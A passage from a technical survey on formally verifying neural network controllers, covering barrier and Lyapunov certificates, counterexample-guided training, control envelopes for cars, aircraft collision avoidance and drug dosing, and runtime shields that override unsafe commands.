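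They tested the method on six networks of about 220 units that identify speakers from voice samples. Each of the 2,850 queries asked whether small changes to an input could make the network rank the second most likely speaker above the first after 2 to 20 time steps. The method proved that they couldn't in 1,919 cases (67%) and gave no answer in the rest. On a smaller network, it settled a query with 180 time steps in 2.5 seconds, while a tool based on unrolling hadn't finished after 24 hours. The method proved fewer properties on longer inputs because the linear bounds keep growing with time, while the real values in memory mostly don't.

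### Checking lane-keeping controllers against an invariant set

For vehicles, controlled invariant sets from control theory are another source of candidates. From every state in such a set, some available command keeps the system inside the set. To check a network against the set, one checks whether the network gives such a command at every state in it. If it does, the set is an inductive invariant of the closed loop. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* computes such sets for lane keeping, among other examples.

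The result of the check depends on which disturbances the set has to withstand. In lane keeping, the path ahead acts as a disturbance because it changes where the car should be. A worst-case analysis assumes that an adversary chooses the path and that the controller can't foresee the next choice. But a car can sense part of the path in advance, so one study of neural lane-keeping controllers builds its set on the assumption that the controller has this preview. This set contains the worst-case set and is closer to realistic driving. Checking a controller then means running a collection of input–output queries on a network verifier.

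The study falsified three neural controllers within minutes. It found counterexamples even when a controller matched the normal driving performance of model predictive control, a standard method that plans by optimising over a model of the car. Using the preview also produced fewer false alarms than using the worst-case assumption.

A counterexample here is a state in the set from which the network's command fails to keep the car in the set. This alone doesn't show that the car would leave its lane, but it gives the engineer a specific situation to test, in which a better command was available.

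Other methods adapt the set to a given network. *A mixed-integer framework for analyzing neural network-based controllers for piecewise affine systems* (2025) uses over-approximations of the states the system can reach in k steps under a given controller to compute sets that the system can't leave under any bounded disturbance. The network can also be adapted to the set during training. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) make the certificate part of training, so that the trained controller comes with a polytope that the system provably never leaves.

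## Can the invariant itself be learned?

Zhou and Tripakis wrote their candidate invariant by hand. That works for a point in a maze, but few people could write a suitable set for a system with a dozen interacting variables. An alternative is to train a second neural network to describe the set, though a verifier still has to check the resulting candidate.

### Barrier certificates

A network's output is a number, whereas an invariant is a set of states. A *barrier certificate* connects the two. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state, and the invariant consists of the states where that number is at most zero. If f(x) is the state that follows x, B has to meet three conditions:

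1. B(x) ≤ 0 in every initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state.
3. B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) in every state where B(x) ≤ 0.

The set where B(x) ≤ 0 contains the initial states by condition 1 and no unsafe states by condition 2. If x is in the set, then B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) ≤ 0 by condition 3, so f(x) is in it too. The set is therefore an inductive invariant that proves safety.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, credit the idea to Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004). Engineers have often looked for B among polynomials, using an optimisation method that generally requires the system's equations to be polynomial too. A neural network can represent many other kinds of function.

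The system x′ = 0.5x + 0.4N(x) from the discussion of reachable states has a barrier certificate with only two hidden units. The system starts in [0.8, 1] and has to stay between −0.2 and 1.2. The certificate is

B(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(−x) − 1.

B(x) equals x − 1 for positive x and −5x − 1 for negative x, so B(x) ≤ 0 exactly when x is between −0.2 and 1. That interval contains the initial states and no unsafe ones. From a state x in the interval, the system moves to 0.9x if x is positive and to 0.5x if x is negative. B decreases in both cases, so condition 3 holds.

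Condition 3 requires slightly more than an inductive set. The function x(x − 1) is at most zero exactly on [0, 1], which is also inductive for this system. But the function rises from −0.16 at x = 0.2 to about −0.148 after one step, at x = 0.18, so it fails condition 3. Alavi and colleagues use a looser condition that such functions satisfy, because it only requires B to stay below a threshold.

### Lyapunov functions

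A barrier certificate proves that a system avoids certain states, but not that it reaches a target state. A *Lyapunov function* also proves convergence to the target. It is zero there, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the system arrives. Engineers often compare it to energy that the system gradually loses.

In the example, B(x) + 1 is a Lyapunov function for the target 0, so every run approaches 0. The modulo-4 counter has a barrier certificate but no Lyapunov function. A function that is 0 on the states 0 to 3 and 1 on all other states proves that the counter never reaches 5. But no function can decrease at every step, because the counter returns to its starting state every four steps.

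A Lyapunov function can also prove safety. The states where it is below any fixed level form an inductive set, so the system is safe if some level separates the initial states from the unsafe ones.

### Training on the verifier's counterexamples

*Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* alternates between training and verification. ("Inductive" here refers to generalising from examples, not to proof by induction.) The procedure has four steps:

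1. Sample states from the whole state space and compute the successor of each one.
2. Train a network B to satisfy the three conditions at the sampled states. The loss measures by how much B violates them.
3. Ask a verifier for any state, sampled or not, that violates a condition.
4. If there is one, add it and some nearby states to the samples and return to step 2. If the verifier proves that there is none, B is a barrier certificate.

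Suppose that in the example above, training has to find the weight w in B(x) = ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(−x) − 1 from the samples −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 1.5. To leave a margin, the loss requires B to be at least 0.5 at unsafe samples. With w = 3, B equals 0.5 at both unsafe samples, −0.5 and 1.5, and meets all the other requirements, so the loss is zero. But B is not a barrier certificate, because −0.3 is unsafe and B(−0.3) = −0.1.

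If the verifier returns −0.3 and the procedure adds it to the samples, the margin requires 0.3w − 1 ≥ 0.5, so w must be at least 5. With w = 5, B is the certificate given earlier. Without the margin, any w above 3.34 would satisfy the condition at the new sample, and w could take many rounds of training to approach 5.

A proof depends on the verifier's result, not on the training loss. A loss of zero shows only that the conditions hold at the samples, however many there are, and a network with a nonzero loss can miss some of the extra margins and still satisfy the conditions.

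The samples have to include states that no run visits, such as −0.3, because condition 2 covers all unsafe states and condition 3 covers the whole candidate set. Such samples are easier to collect for an invariant than for a policy, because a computer can use a model of the system to calculate the successor of any state, and no expert has to demonstrate what to do in that state.

In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure on an artificial system with two state variables. They trained a network with four hidden units on 1,000 sampled states. The first candidate was positive in part of the initial set and too low in a corner of the unsafe set. dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions, found a counterexample. They added 20 points near it and retrained the network, and dReal then found no violation.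 A polynomial system took seven rounds. The loop is not guaranteed to end, because retraining to fix one violation can create another.

However, the proof for the artificial system has a gap. dReal checked only the square where both variables are between −2 and 2, and the underlying theorem assumes that runs never leave the state space. Some runs do leave this square, such as the one that starts at (1.5, −1), where both variables grow. The certificate doesn't cover what happens after a run leaves.

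### Certificates that may rise for a few steps

Wooding and colleagues use a relaxed kind of certificate, based on k-induction, that lets B rise temporarily. For a chosen number of steps k and a tolerance ε, the conditions are:

- B(x) ≤ 0 in every initial state.
- B(x) > (k − 1)ε in every unsafe state.
- From any state where B(x) ≤ (k − 1)ε, one step raises B by at most ε.
- From any state where B(x) ≤ 0, B is no higher after k steps than at the start.

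If a run starts where B ≤ 0, then B can rise to at most (k − 1)ε over the next k − 1 steps, which is too low for an unsafe state. After k steps, B is at or below zero again, so the same argument applies. With k = 1, these are the ordinary conditions.

For example, suppose a system takes (x, y) to (1.5y, x/3). Both variables start between −1 and 1, and a state is unsafe if either is larger than 2 in absolute value. Two steps halve both variables, but a single step can increase one of them. From (0, 1), the system goes to (1.5, 0) and then to (0, 0.5), so the simple function B = max(|x|, |y|) − 1 goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to −0.5. B therefore fails the ordinary conditions, but it meets all four relaxed conditions with k = 2 and ε = 1.

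With the relaxed conditions, a simpler function may be enough, which can make training easier. Like k-induction itself, they don't make more systems provable. In this example, max(|x|, 1.5|y|) − 1.5 satisfies the ordinary conditions.

In the experiment with the artificial system, k was 2 and ε was 0.1. When Wooding and colleagues checked the finished certificate against the ordinary conditions, dReal found a violation near (0.64, −2). They conclude that only the relaxed conditions gave a valid solution, but they tested only this one function, and another might satisfy the ordinary conditions. They also report that relaxed certificates generally needed fewer rounds of training, but give no figures.

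### When nobody has written down the dynamics

A verifier needs a formula for f, and Wooding and colleagues recover one from data. They assume that each variable's next value is a weighted sum of terms from a known list, or *dictionary*, with only the weights unknown. For the artificial system, the dictionary has six terms: the two variables x₁ and x₂, e^(−x₁), e^(−x₂), sin²(x₁) and cos²(x₁). Each observed step gives one linear equation for the weights of each variable, so six steps determine all the weights if the observations are varied enough. Wooding and colleagues used a single run of length 7.

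The result is the exact formula, so the certificate is valid for the true system. This depends on the dictionary containing every term that matters and the measurements being free of noise. Extra terms do no harm because their weights come out as zero. Wooding and colleagues point to work that could extend the method to noisy data or to missing terms whose size has a known limit.

### How large a certificate can tools check?

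Condition 3 is harder to check than a claim about a network alone, because it involves B at both x and f(x), and f may contain a second network as the controller. In a continuous-time system there is no next state, so the condition concerns the direction in which the state moves. Two verification methods from 2025 address this continuous case.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, 2025) check the boundary of the candidate set. If the motion never points outwards there, no run can leave the set. A ReLU network is affine on each of its regions, so the boundary consists of flat pieces. The algorithm finds one piece by repeatedly halving a line segment between an initial state and an unsafe one. It then moves from each piece to its neighbours until it finds no new ones, and checks every piece for a point where the motion leads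 out of the set. If the boundary has several separate parts, the algorithm finds only one of them.

Ren and colleagues tested 24 candidate certificates for four systems. They proved 17 correct and showed that the other seven were false. An earlier method proved only five of the 24 and gave no answer for the rest. The table shows the smallest and largest network for each system.

| Variables | Hidden units | Result | Time |
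|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | proved | 4 s |
| 2 | 96 + 96 | refuted | 13 min |
| 3 | 32 | proved | 5 s |
| 3 | 96 + 96 | proved | 5.5 h |
| 4 (linear system) | 16 | proved | 10 s |
| 4 (linear system) | 24 + 24 | refuted | 6.3 h |
| 6 | 8 + 8 | proved | 6 min |
| 6 | 12 + 12 | refuted | 8.6 h |

The time rises quickly with the number of variables. A network of 24 units with six variables took far longer than a network of 192 units with two.

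In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) avoid listing the pieces by dividing the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions). They extend bound propagation to bound the network's slope as well as its output on each simplex. If the bounds neither prove nor refute the condition on a simplex, the method splits it in two at the midpoint of its longest edge and checks each half. The method also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh, which Vertovec and colleagues used in all their experiments.

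For one system, the new method took 1.7 seconds on a network with two layers of 64 units, while dReal took 635 seconds on the same network. For another, dReal ran out of time on a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, and the new method finished in 145 seconds. Network size is only part of the difficulty, since on a different benchmark the new method needed about 3 million simplices and 36 minutes for a network with two layers of 64 units.

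Vertovec and colleagues verify a *control barrier function*, which describes a controlled invariant set. Another component still has to choose safe commands while the system runs.

### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, applied the training loop to a harder problem, in which a spacecraft has to dock with another by firing thrusters in two directions. Its speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre between the two spacecraft, so it has to slow down as it approaches. The state has two position and two velocity variables.

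Over 4,000 simulated runs each, controllers with two layers of 16 or 32 units always docked but obeyed the speed limit in only 30% and 5% of runs, respectively. Controllers with two layers of 64 units always did both, but those with two layers of 200 obeyed the limit in only 92% of runs.

The proof methods described earlier were also unpromising. Docking took at least 50 steps on average for every controller, so unrolling would need 50 or more copies of the network. Mandal and colleagues expected induction to be difficult too, because the craft often approaches in an irregular spiral, for which an inductive property is hard to find. The obvious candidate, that the craft stays inside a certain box, is not inductive. A craft at the edge of the box and moving outwards satisfies this property, but its weak thrusters can't stop it before it leaves, so this state is a counterexample to induction.

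They therefore trained a function V that combines a barrier certificate with a Lyapunov function. V is at most 1 in the initial states and at least 1.00001 in the unsafe ones. From any state outside the goal where V is at most 1, each step either reaches the goal or lowers V by at least 10⁻⁷. V therefore never rises above 1 before the craft docks, so the craft stays safe. V also has a lowest possible value, so it can't keep falling by that much forever, and the craft eventually reaches the goal. This could take a long time, because V can take up to 10 million steps to fall by 1.

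The controller had two layers of 20 units and the certificate two layers of 30. Each round of the loop trained both together until the loss was exactly zero, then used Marabou to search for violations. The number of rounds needed varied widely between trials.

Mandal and colleagues ran five trials for each range of starting positions, with a limit of 12 hours per trial. The basic method succeeded only once, for positions within 1 metre of the target in each direction. They then fixed V at −10 throughout the goal region and at 1.2 throughout the unsafe region, so that training had to shape only the values in between. With this change, all five trials succeeded for positions within 2 metres, in two hours on average. Some trials succeeded at 3 metres, but none did at 4 or 5.

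To cover a larger starting region, they built the proof in stages. The first controller brings the craft from a small region to the dock. Each later controller starts from a larger region and only has to reach the states that the previous stage's certificate already covers. A simple rule determines which controller is used. Five stages covered starting positions within 11 metres in each direction, and the successful certificate took a little over 5.7 hours to produce.

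No tool in the 2026 competition proved the docking benchmark as posed, even though it covers only 40 seconds. The proof by Mandal and colleagues holds for unlimited time, but the two tasks are not directly comparable because the competition supplies a fixed controller, while Mandal and colleagues could choose small networks and retrain them until a proof succeeded. Their guarantee applies to the five retrained controllers, not to the one that reinforcement learning originally produced.

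### Certificates for thousands of variables

The certificates discussed so far are for systems with at most six variables. Alavi and colleagues produced certificates for systems with up to 13,659 variables without using a solver. They could do this because their systems are *monotone*, meaning that if every variable and input is at least as high in one run as in another, every variable is still at least as high after the next step. Road traffic often behaves like this, since adding cars to every stretch of road now doesn't reduce the number on any stretch later.

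An unsafe state must also remain unsafe when any of its variables is raised. This is true of many limits on congestion or concentration. Alavi and colleagues prove that under these assumptions a safe system always has a barrier certificate that is itself monotone.

The benefit is that testing one state can cover infinitely many others. Suppose the variables are never negative and a state is unsafe when any of them exceeds 0.5. If a simulator starts with every variable at 0.5 and none exceeds 0.5 after one step, the same is true for every starting state in the box from 0 to 0.5, because all of those states are at or below the one tested. That single simulation proves that the box is an inductive invariant, whether the system has two variables or ten thousand, so the number of variables has little effect on how hard such a system is to certify.

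If one test isn't enough, the method divides the state space into boxes and trains a monotone network to meet the conditions at their corners. A training loss of zero then amounts to a proof, which is an exception to the rule that a low loss proves nothing. This works only because the network is monotone, so conditions that hold at a box's corners also hold at all the states in between.

The network has to be monotone too. The simplest way to guarantee this is to forbid negative weights, but with ReLU units the network can then represent only convex functions. Alavi and colleagues instead take the minimum of several monotone functions, which lets the network represent more complicated sets. In a comparison on two large systems, only this design led to a certificate within 12 hours.

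The largest example is a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators with the layout of a European power-grid model. The method trained a controller and a certificate together in about 13 minutes, with 13,666 simulator queries. Each oscillator has its own control input with a range of π/2, while the phases only have to stay below π/8. This gives the controller a lot of influence, so the task is probably easier than one would expect from the number of variables.

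Fossil 2.0, a general counterexample-guided tool, certified a population model with two species in 47.5 seconds but found no certificate for three species within 12 hours. The method of Alavi and colleagues took about 6 seconds for three species and 10 for a hundred. Fossil doesn't assume that the system is monotone, so the comparison mainly shows how much that assumption helps.

The guarantee that the number of queries grows at most in proportion to the number of variables also requires that the number of boxes not grow with the number of variables. Cutting each variable's range in half would produce 2ⁿ boxes for n variables. Even a traffic model with two variables needed 103,000 boxes for a proof that covered only one step ahead, while a k-inductive certificate with k = 100 needed only four. For a freeway with 1,000 sections, the proof used k = 50,000 and 151,001 queries, and took about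 9 minutes.

Many controlled systems are not monotone. If a car with cruise control is further forward, it is closer to the car ahead, so the controller brakes harder and a higher position leads to a lower speed. Alavi and colleagues argue that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But all their benchmarks were already monotone, so the experiments don't show how well such embeddings work. Monotonicity also has to be established from knowledge of the system, because a finite number of simulations can't prove it. If the system isn't monotone, the corner tests prove nothing about the other states.

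### What if the model is wrong?

A certificate, like any proof about a closed loop, depends on the model of the environment, which here is the formula or simulator that gives f. For example, Mandal and colleagues use a linear approximation of orbital motion. Alavi and colleagues describe their systems as unknown, but their method must be able to start the system in arbitrary states. It isn't possible to set 1,000 sections of a real freeway to chosen traffic densities, so in practice the method needs a simulator, and the certificate is a proof about that simulator.

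A model can fit its data closely and still be wrong elsewhere. Suppose a system follows x′ = 0.8x + 0.1x², but the dictionary contains only x. An observed step from 1 to 0.9 then gives the model x′ = 0.9x. Under this model, the interval from 0 to 3 is inductive, since 3 goes to 2.7. In the real system, 3 goes to 3.3 and the state keeps growing. The next observed step goes from 0.9 to 0.801, while the model predicts 0.81, so an exact measurement would reveal the mistake. But if the measurements are only accurate to within 0.01, the data look consistent with the model.

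Part of the answer is to prove the conditions with room to spare. In the example with B(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(−x) − 1, the invariant is the interval from −0.2 to 1, and one step takes it into the interval from −0.1 to 0.9. The real next state can therefore differ from the predicted one by up to 0.1 at every step, and the system still never leaves the invariant. These errors don't add up over time, because the proof for each step allows the state to be anywhere in the invariant. One can also treat the error as a disturbance and ask the verifier to cover every value within a given range. Alavi and colleagues do this for inputs that nobody controls. (For random disturbances, related certificates bound the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.)

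Someone must still show that the model's error is at most 0.1 in every state in the invariant, including states that no run has visited. If the model was learned from data, this is the same difficulty that the network posed. A smaller invariant reduces the number of states in which the model has to be accurate, but it can also remove the room for error. For example, the interval from 0 to 1 is inductive for the same system, but 0 goes to exactly 0, so any downward error there takes the state outside the interval.

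## Can a safety proof made without the network be carried over to it?

A certificate like the one for spacecraft docking applies only to particular trained controllers, and after any retraining someone has to check it again or replace it. The alternative is to reason about how the physical system behaves over time just once, for a whole family of controllers. An engineer works out which commands are acceptable in each state and proves that any controller issuing only those commands keeps the system inside an invariant. The engineer then either shows that the network issues only acceptable commands or adds a mechanism that overrides it when it doesn't.

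### Control envelopes

A *control envelope* specifies which commands a controller may give in each state. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses a simple example in which a car's position p must stay positive. The controller sets the car's velocity v directly and acts at least once every T seconds. The envelope permits every v for which p + Tv > 0.

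The invariant is p > 0. After any time t up to T, the car is at p + tv, which lies between p and p + Tv. Both are positive, so the car's position is still positive at the next decision, where the same argument applies. The proof therefore holds for unlimited time and for every controller that stays within the envelope. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) generalizes the argument to systems with disturbances.

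The safety guarantee holds for a network N that takes p as input and outputs v if p + T·N(p) > 0 for every positive p. With T = 0.5, −ReLU(p) satisfies this condition because p − 0.5p is positive, but −3·ReLU(p) does not because p − 1.5p is negative. The condition concerns only the network, and it is the only part to check again after retraining.

Like Zhou and Tripakis's bridge predicate, the envelope separates the network's part of the induction check from the environment's. But Zhou and Tripakis compute the bridge from a given network's output bounds, whereas the envelope is defined beforehand, without reference to any network.

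### From an envelope to a question about the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this into a general method called VerSAILLE. It relies on differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, and on KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for that logic. The method has four steps:

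1. Model the system as a loop in which the controller picks any command in the envelope and the physics then runs for at most T seconds. Use an inductive invariant to prove in KeYmaera X that the loop is always safe.
2. Turn the envelope into a formula that tests whether it permits a given command in a given state. A technique called ModelPlex derives this formula together with a proof that it is correct.
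3. Ask a network verifier for a state in the invariant where the network's command fails the test.
4. If there is none, every step the network takes from the invariant is one that the original proof already covers, so the system with the network is safe too.

For cruise control, the invariant is that the gap p is positive and at least the emergency stopping distance, v²/(2B). The envelope always permits full braking. It permits a constant relative speed when 2B(p + Tv) > v², the condition given at the start, and other accelerations under similar conditions.

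Most network verifiers can't handle the v² in these conditions because they accept only linear ones. N3V, a tool built by Teuber and colleagues, replaces the nonlinear terms with linear approximations and passes the queries to an existing verifier. Any counterexample the verifier finds may come from the approximation, so N3V takes the surrounding region of inputs, on which the network is affine, and uses an SMT solver to check the exact condition there. This makes the procedure complete as well as sound.

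N3V found that a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 units gave unsafe commands on about 3% of its inputs, and some of those commands led to crashes. The network was then retrained twice, with about 13% of the runs starting in the regions N3V had identified. N3V checked the retrained network in 124 seconds. The only unsafe region left had gaps below 0.08 and low relative speeds, where an emergency-braking rule can take over. Of four closed-loop tools tried on the original network, only NNV proved anything. It took 711 seconds to prove that the system stays safe for 0.1 seconds when it starts from 0.009% of the states.

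The guarantee has no time limit, but it applies to a run only while the gap is at most 100 and the relative speed is between −200 and 200, the range the check covered. If the car ahead gets further away than 100, the proof no longer applies to what the network does.

### Collision avoidance for aircraft

VerticalCAS is a neural version of part of ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing to help pilots avoid other aircraft. It gives vertical advice, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It has a separate network for each previous advisory. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 units and chooses among nine advisories. VerticalCAS is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

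Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe for this task. They checked eight of the networks against it, assuming that the other aircraft flies level. The inputs covered height differences up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds up to 100 feet per second, and times from 6 to 40 seconds before a possible collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time | Counterexample regions | First counterexample after |
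|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 21 min | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 17 min | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.5 h | 49,428 | 2 min |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.2 h | 34,658 | 5 min |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.1 h | 5,360 | 58 min |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.9 h | 11,323 | 22 min |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.7 h | 5,259 | 83 min |
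| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.5 h | 7,846 | 32 min |

Verification took a long time for the unsafe networks because it listed every unsafe region instead of stopping at the first. The conditions were also complicated. Naively rewriting one of them could have produced 39 trillion separate queries, while N3V needed about 19,000. For the "do not climb" network, the linear approximation alone gave false counterexamples, so the proof needed the exact check.

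Advice outside the envelope doesn't necessarily lead to a near collision, but for each of the six unsafe networks, the study gives a specific encounter that ends in one. In one encounter, the pilot is already climbing on the system's advice when the network issues an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the near collision occurs 6 seconds later.

The two positive results are limited in scope. The analysis left out the advisory "clear of conflict", and a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well when the other aircraft was climbing or descending. VerticalCAS also switches networks whenever its advice changes, so an encounter that starts with a safe network can continue with an unsafe one.

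In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. The Zeppelin didn't crash in a test of 30,000 steps, but N3V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in the tests because the simulator drew each gust at random. The proof had to cover every sequence within the wind's limits, however improbable.

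### A limit on drug doses

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, June 2026) applies the same division of labour to the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, takes this concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as inputs, and outputs a proposed dose every 12 hours.

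In the model, a dose makes the concentration rise to a peak and then fall, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. The network has to satisfy one condition: whenever the current concentration is within the limit, that concentration plus the peak from the proposed dose must also be within the limit. For instance, if the limit is 20 and each unit of the drug adds at most 0.02, the network may propose a dose of up to 250 units at a concentration of 15.

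The proof is by induction over doses. When a new dose is due, earlier doses have already peaked, so their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds no more than its own peak, so the concentration stays within the limit until the next decision, when the same argument applies. Sirman and colleagues proved this in Rocq, a proof assistant, for any network that satisfies the condition. The specification language Vehicle passed the condition to Marabou, which checked it for the trained network. Vehicle then exported the result to Rocq.

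This work demonstrates a method and is not ready for use with patients. The model treats the body as a single compartment, and the training data came from 50 simulated patients. Nobody has evaluated the network's doses clinically. The safety condition rules out overdoses but not ineffective treatment, so a network that gave almost none of the drug would also satisfy it. The Rocq proof uses Marabou's answer as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole proof. The induction holds for any patient's absorption and elimination rates, but each Marabou query requires specific values.

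The printed theorem also has a small gap. It adds up only the doses the network gives, so any drug already in the blood affects the first dose but is left out of the total afterwards. Including it shouldn't change the argument as long as that drug has already peaked.

### Overriding the network with a simpler program

The formula that tests commands can also be used while the system operates. Prebet and colleagues describe two ways. A monitor can replace any command that fails the test with one from a fallback controller. If the network gives probabilities for several actions, a *shield* can instead choose the most probable action that passes. Many researchers use "shield" for both. Neither method needs access to the network's weights, so the network can be of any size. Verifying the network beforehand is harder, but it avoids the need for a fallback, which isn't always available.

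*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) builds the fallback from the network itself. Its method searches for a simple program, usually a weighted sum of the state variables, that gives commands similar to the network's and avoids unsafe states in simulation. It then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate for the program. If it finds none, it tries again with a smaller set of initial states. After a successful proof, the method moves on to an initial state that the proof doesn't cover, and it continues until the invariants together contain all the initial states.

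One of their examples is the Duffing oscillator, whose state (x, y) changes according to

x′ = y and y′ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a,

where a is the command and the prime here means the rate of change. Initially x is between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and both have to stay between −5 and 5. The first program found was a = 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant, a region bounded by a fourth-degree polynomial, doesn't contain the initial state (2.249, 2). Starting from there, the method found a second program, a = 0.88x − 2.34y, whose invariant does contain that state. The second invariant leaves out the opposite corner, (−2.5, −2), which the first one includes. Together they cover every initial state.

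The combined program uses the first formula in states inside the first invariant, and the second formula in states that are only in the second. Each formula keeps the system in its own invariant, so no step leaves the union of the two. The union is therefore an inductive invariant of the combined program, though neither formula alone has a proof for all the initial states.

The safety proof for the program does not cover the network, which can behave differently. The shield therefore predicts the state that the network's command would lead to. If that state is in the invariant, the shield allows the command. Otherwise, it uses the program's command.

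Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. The table shows six of the other eight. The oscillator in the table differs from the one in the example and has a filter that brings the number of variables to 18.

| System | Failures without shield | Overrides with shield | Extra running time | Steps to settle: shielded network | Steps to settle: program alone |
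|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shield prevented every failure. The verified program is safe by itself but takes longer to bring the system to a steady state, as the last two columns show, so the network is still worth keeping. Even the oscillator's 93,703 overrides are less than 2% of its 5 million decisions, and 74% of them stopped a command that was unsafe. In the platoon, the network often output another unsafe command right after a correction, so preventing a single failure could take many overrides.

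A larger invariant leads to fewer overrides of the network, but using it can add more running time. In a separate test on the self-driving car, raising the polynomial's degree from 4 to 8 reduced the overrides by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%.

### What a shield's guarantee depends on

The safety argument for a shield does not depend on the network's command being a good one. Network B from the earlier counter example adds 1 at state 10 and so leaves the range from 0 to 10. A shield for that range would predict the 11 and reset the counter instead. The range is then inductive whatever the network outputs, even if its commands are random, and even from 4 to 10, where it had no training data. The network's training distribution still affects how well the system performs and how often the shield has to step in, but not whether the system is safe.

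Safety depends on a safe command always being available. In the cruise-control example, holding a closing speed of 40 at a gap of 10 leaves a gap of 6. There is no collision yet, but stopping takes a distance of 8, so no command can then prevent the crash. A shield that checks only that the next gap is positive can therefore intervene too late, because that property is not inductive. The shield has to check that the next state is in an invariant that the fallback never leaves, and the system has to start inside that invariant.

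The shield also needs an accurate measurement of the current state. Suppose the closing speed is 30 and the true gap is 7, but the sensor reads 8. Holding the speed for 0.1 seconds appears to leave a gap of 5, and the car needs 4.5 to stop, so the shield permits it. The true gap is then 4, and the car crashes. If the sensor's error is never more than 1, subtracting 1 from every reading prevents this. Without a known limit on the error, no margin is certain to be enough.

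Finally, the proof holds only if its model of the system is accurate. Zhu and colleagues prove their programs safe for motion in straight-line steps of 0.01 seconds, an approximation that they note can be poor for strongly nonlinear systems. When they made the pendulum 0.3 kilograms heavier, they had to synthesise a new shield, which took 581 seconds, compared with at least 1,500 seconds to train a network. The old network failed 77 times with the heavier pendulum, and the new shield prevented all of these failures. This repair depended on someone knowing that the weight had changed. Prebet and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a highway-driving benchmark, where the training simulator's behaviour didn't match the written specification.

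An envelope can allow for model errors of limited size. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) does this for a car whose acceleration can differ from the commanded value by a bounded amount. If braking of 100 can be up to 20 weaker than intended, the car may need a distance of 10 instead of 8 to stop from a speed of 40, and the envelope has to allow for the longer distance.

For larger errors, a second monitor compares the observed motion with the model after each step. While the two agree, the learning system may choose only actions that have been proved safe. When they disagree, it may choose any action, because the proof no longer shows which ones are safe. A refined version rewards the system for reducing the disagreement. In experiments, this quickly brought the system back to states where the model was accurate, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will avoid an accident on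 the way.

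## What can be proved about a network on inputs unlike its training data?

A proof about a network over a region of inputs covers every input in that region, including those unlike the training data, because the verifier uses the network's weights and not the training data. The difficulty is writing the specification.

Someone has to describe the region and state which outputs are acceptable throughout it. For cruise control, the invariant provides the region and the control envelope provides the acceptable commands. But people often train a network because nobody can write down the right output for every input. Dietterich notes that machine learning usually has no explicit specification of correctness, although engineers can recognise bad behaviour. For images, the region is also hard to describe.

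Researchers have therefore tried to prove weaker claims that don't need a full specification, for example that the output changes slowly, that confidence stays low on unfamiliar images, or that separately trained networks agree. For systems that use cameras, they have also trained a second network to describe the set of inputs.

### Lipschitz bounds

A *Lipschitz constant* of a network is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most L × d. If the output is 0.9 at some point and L is 2, the output is at least 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5 at every input within a distance of 0.2.

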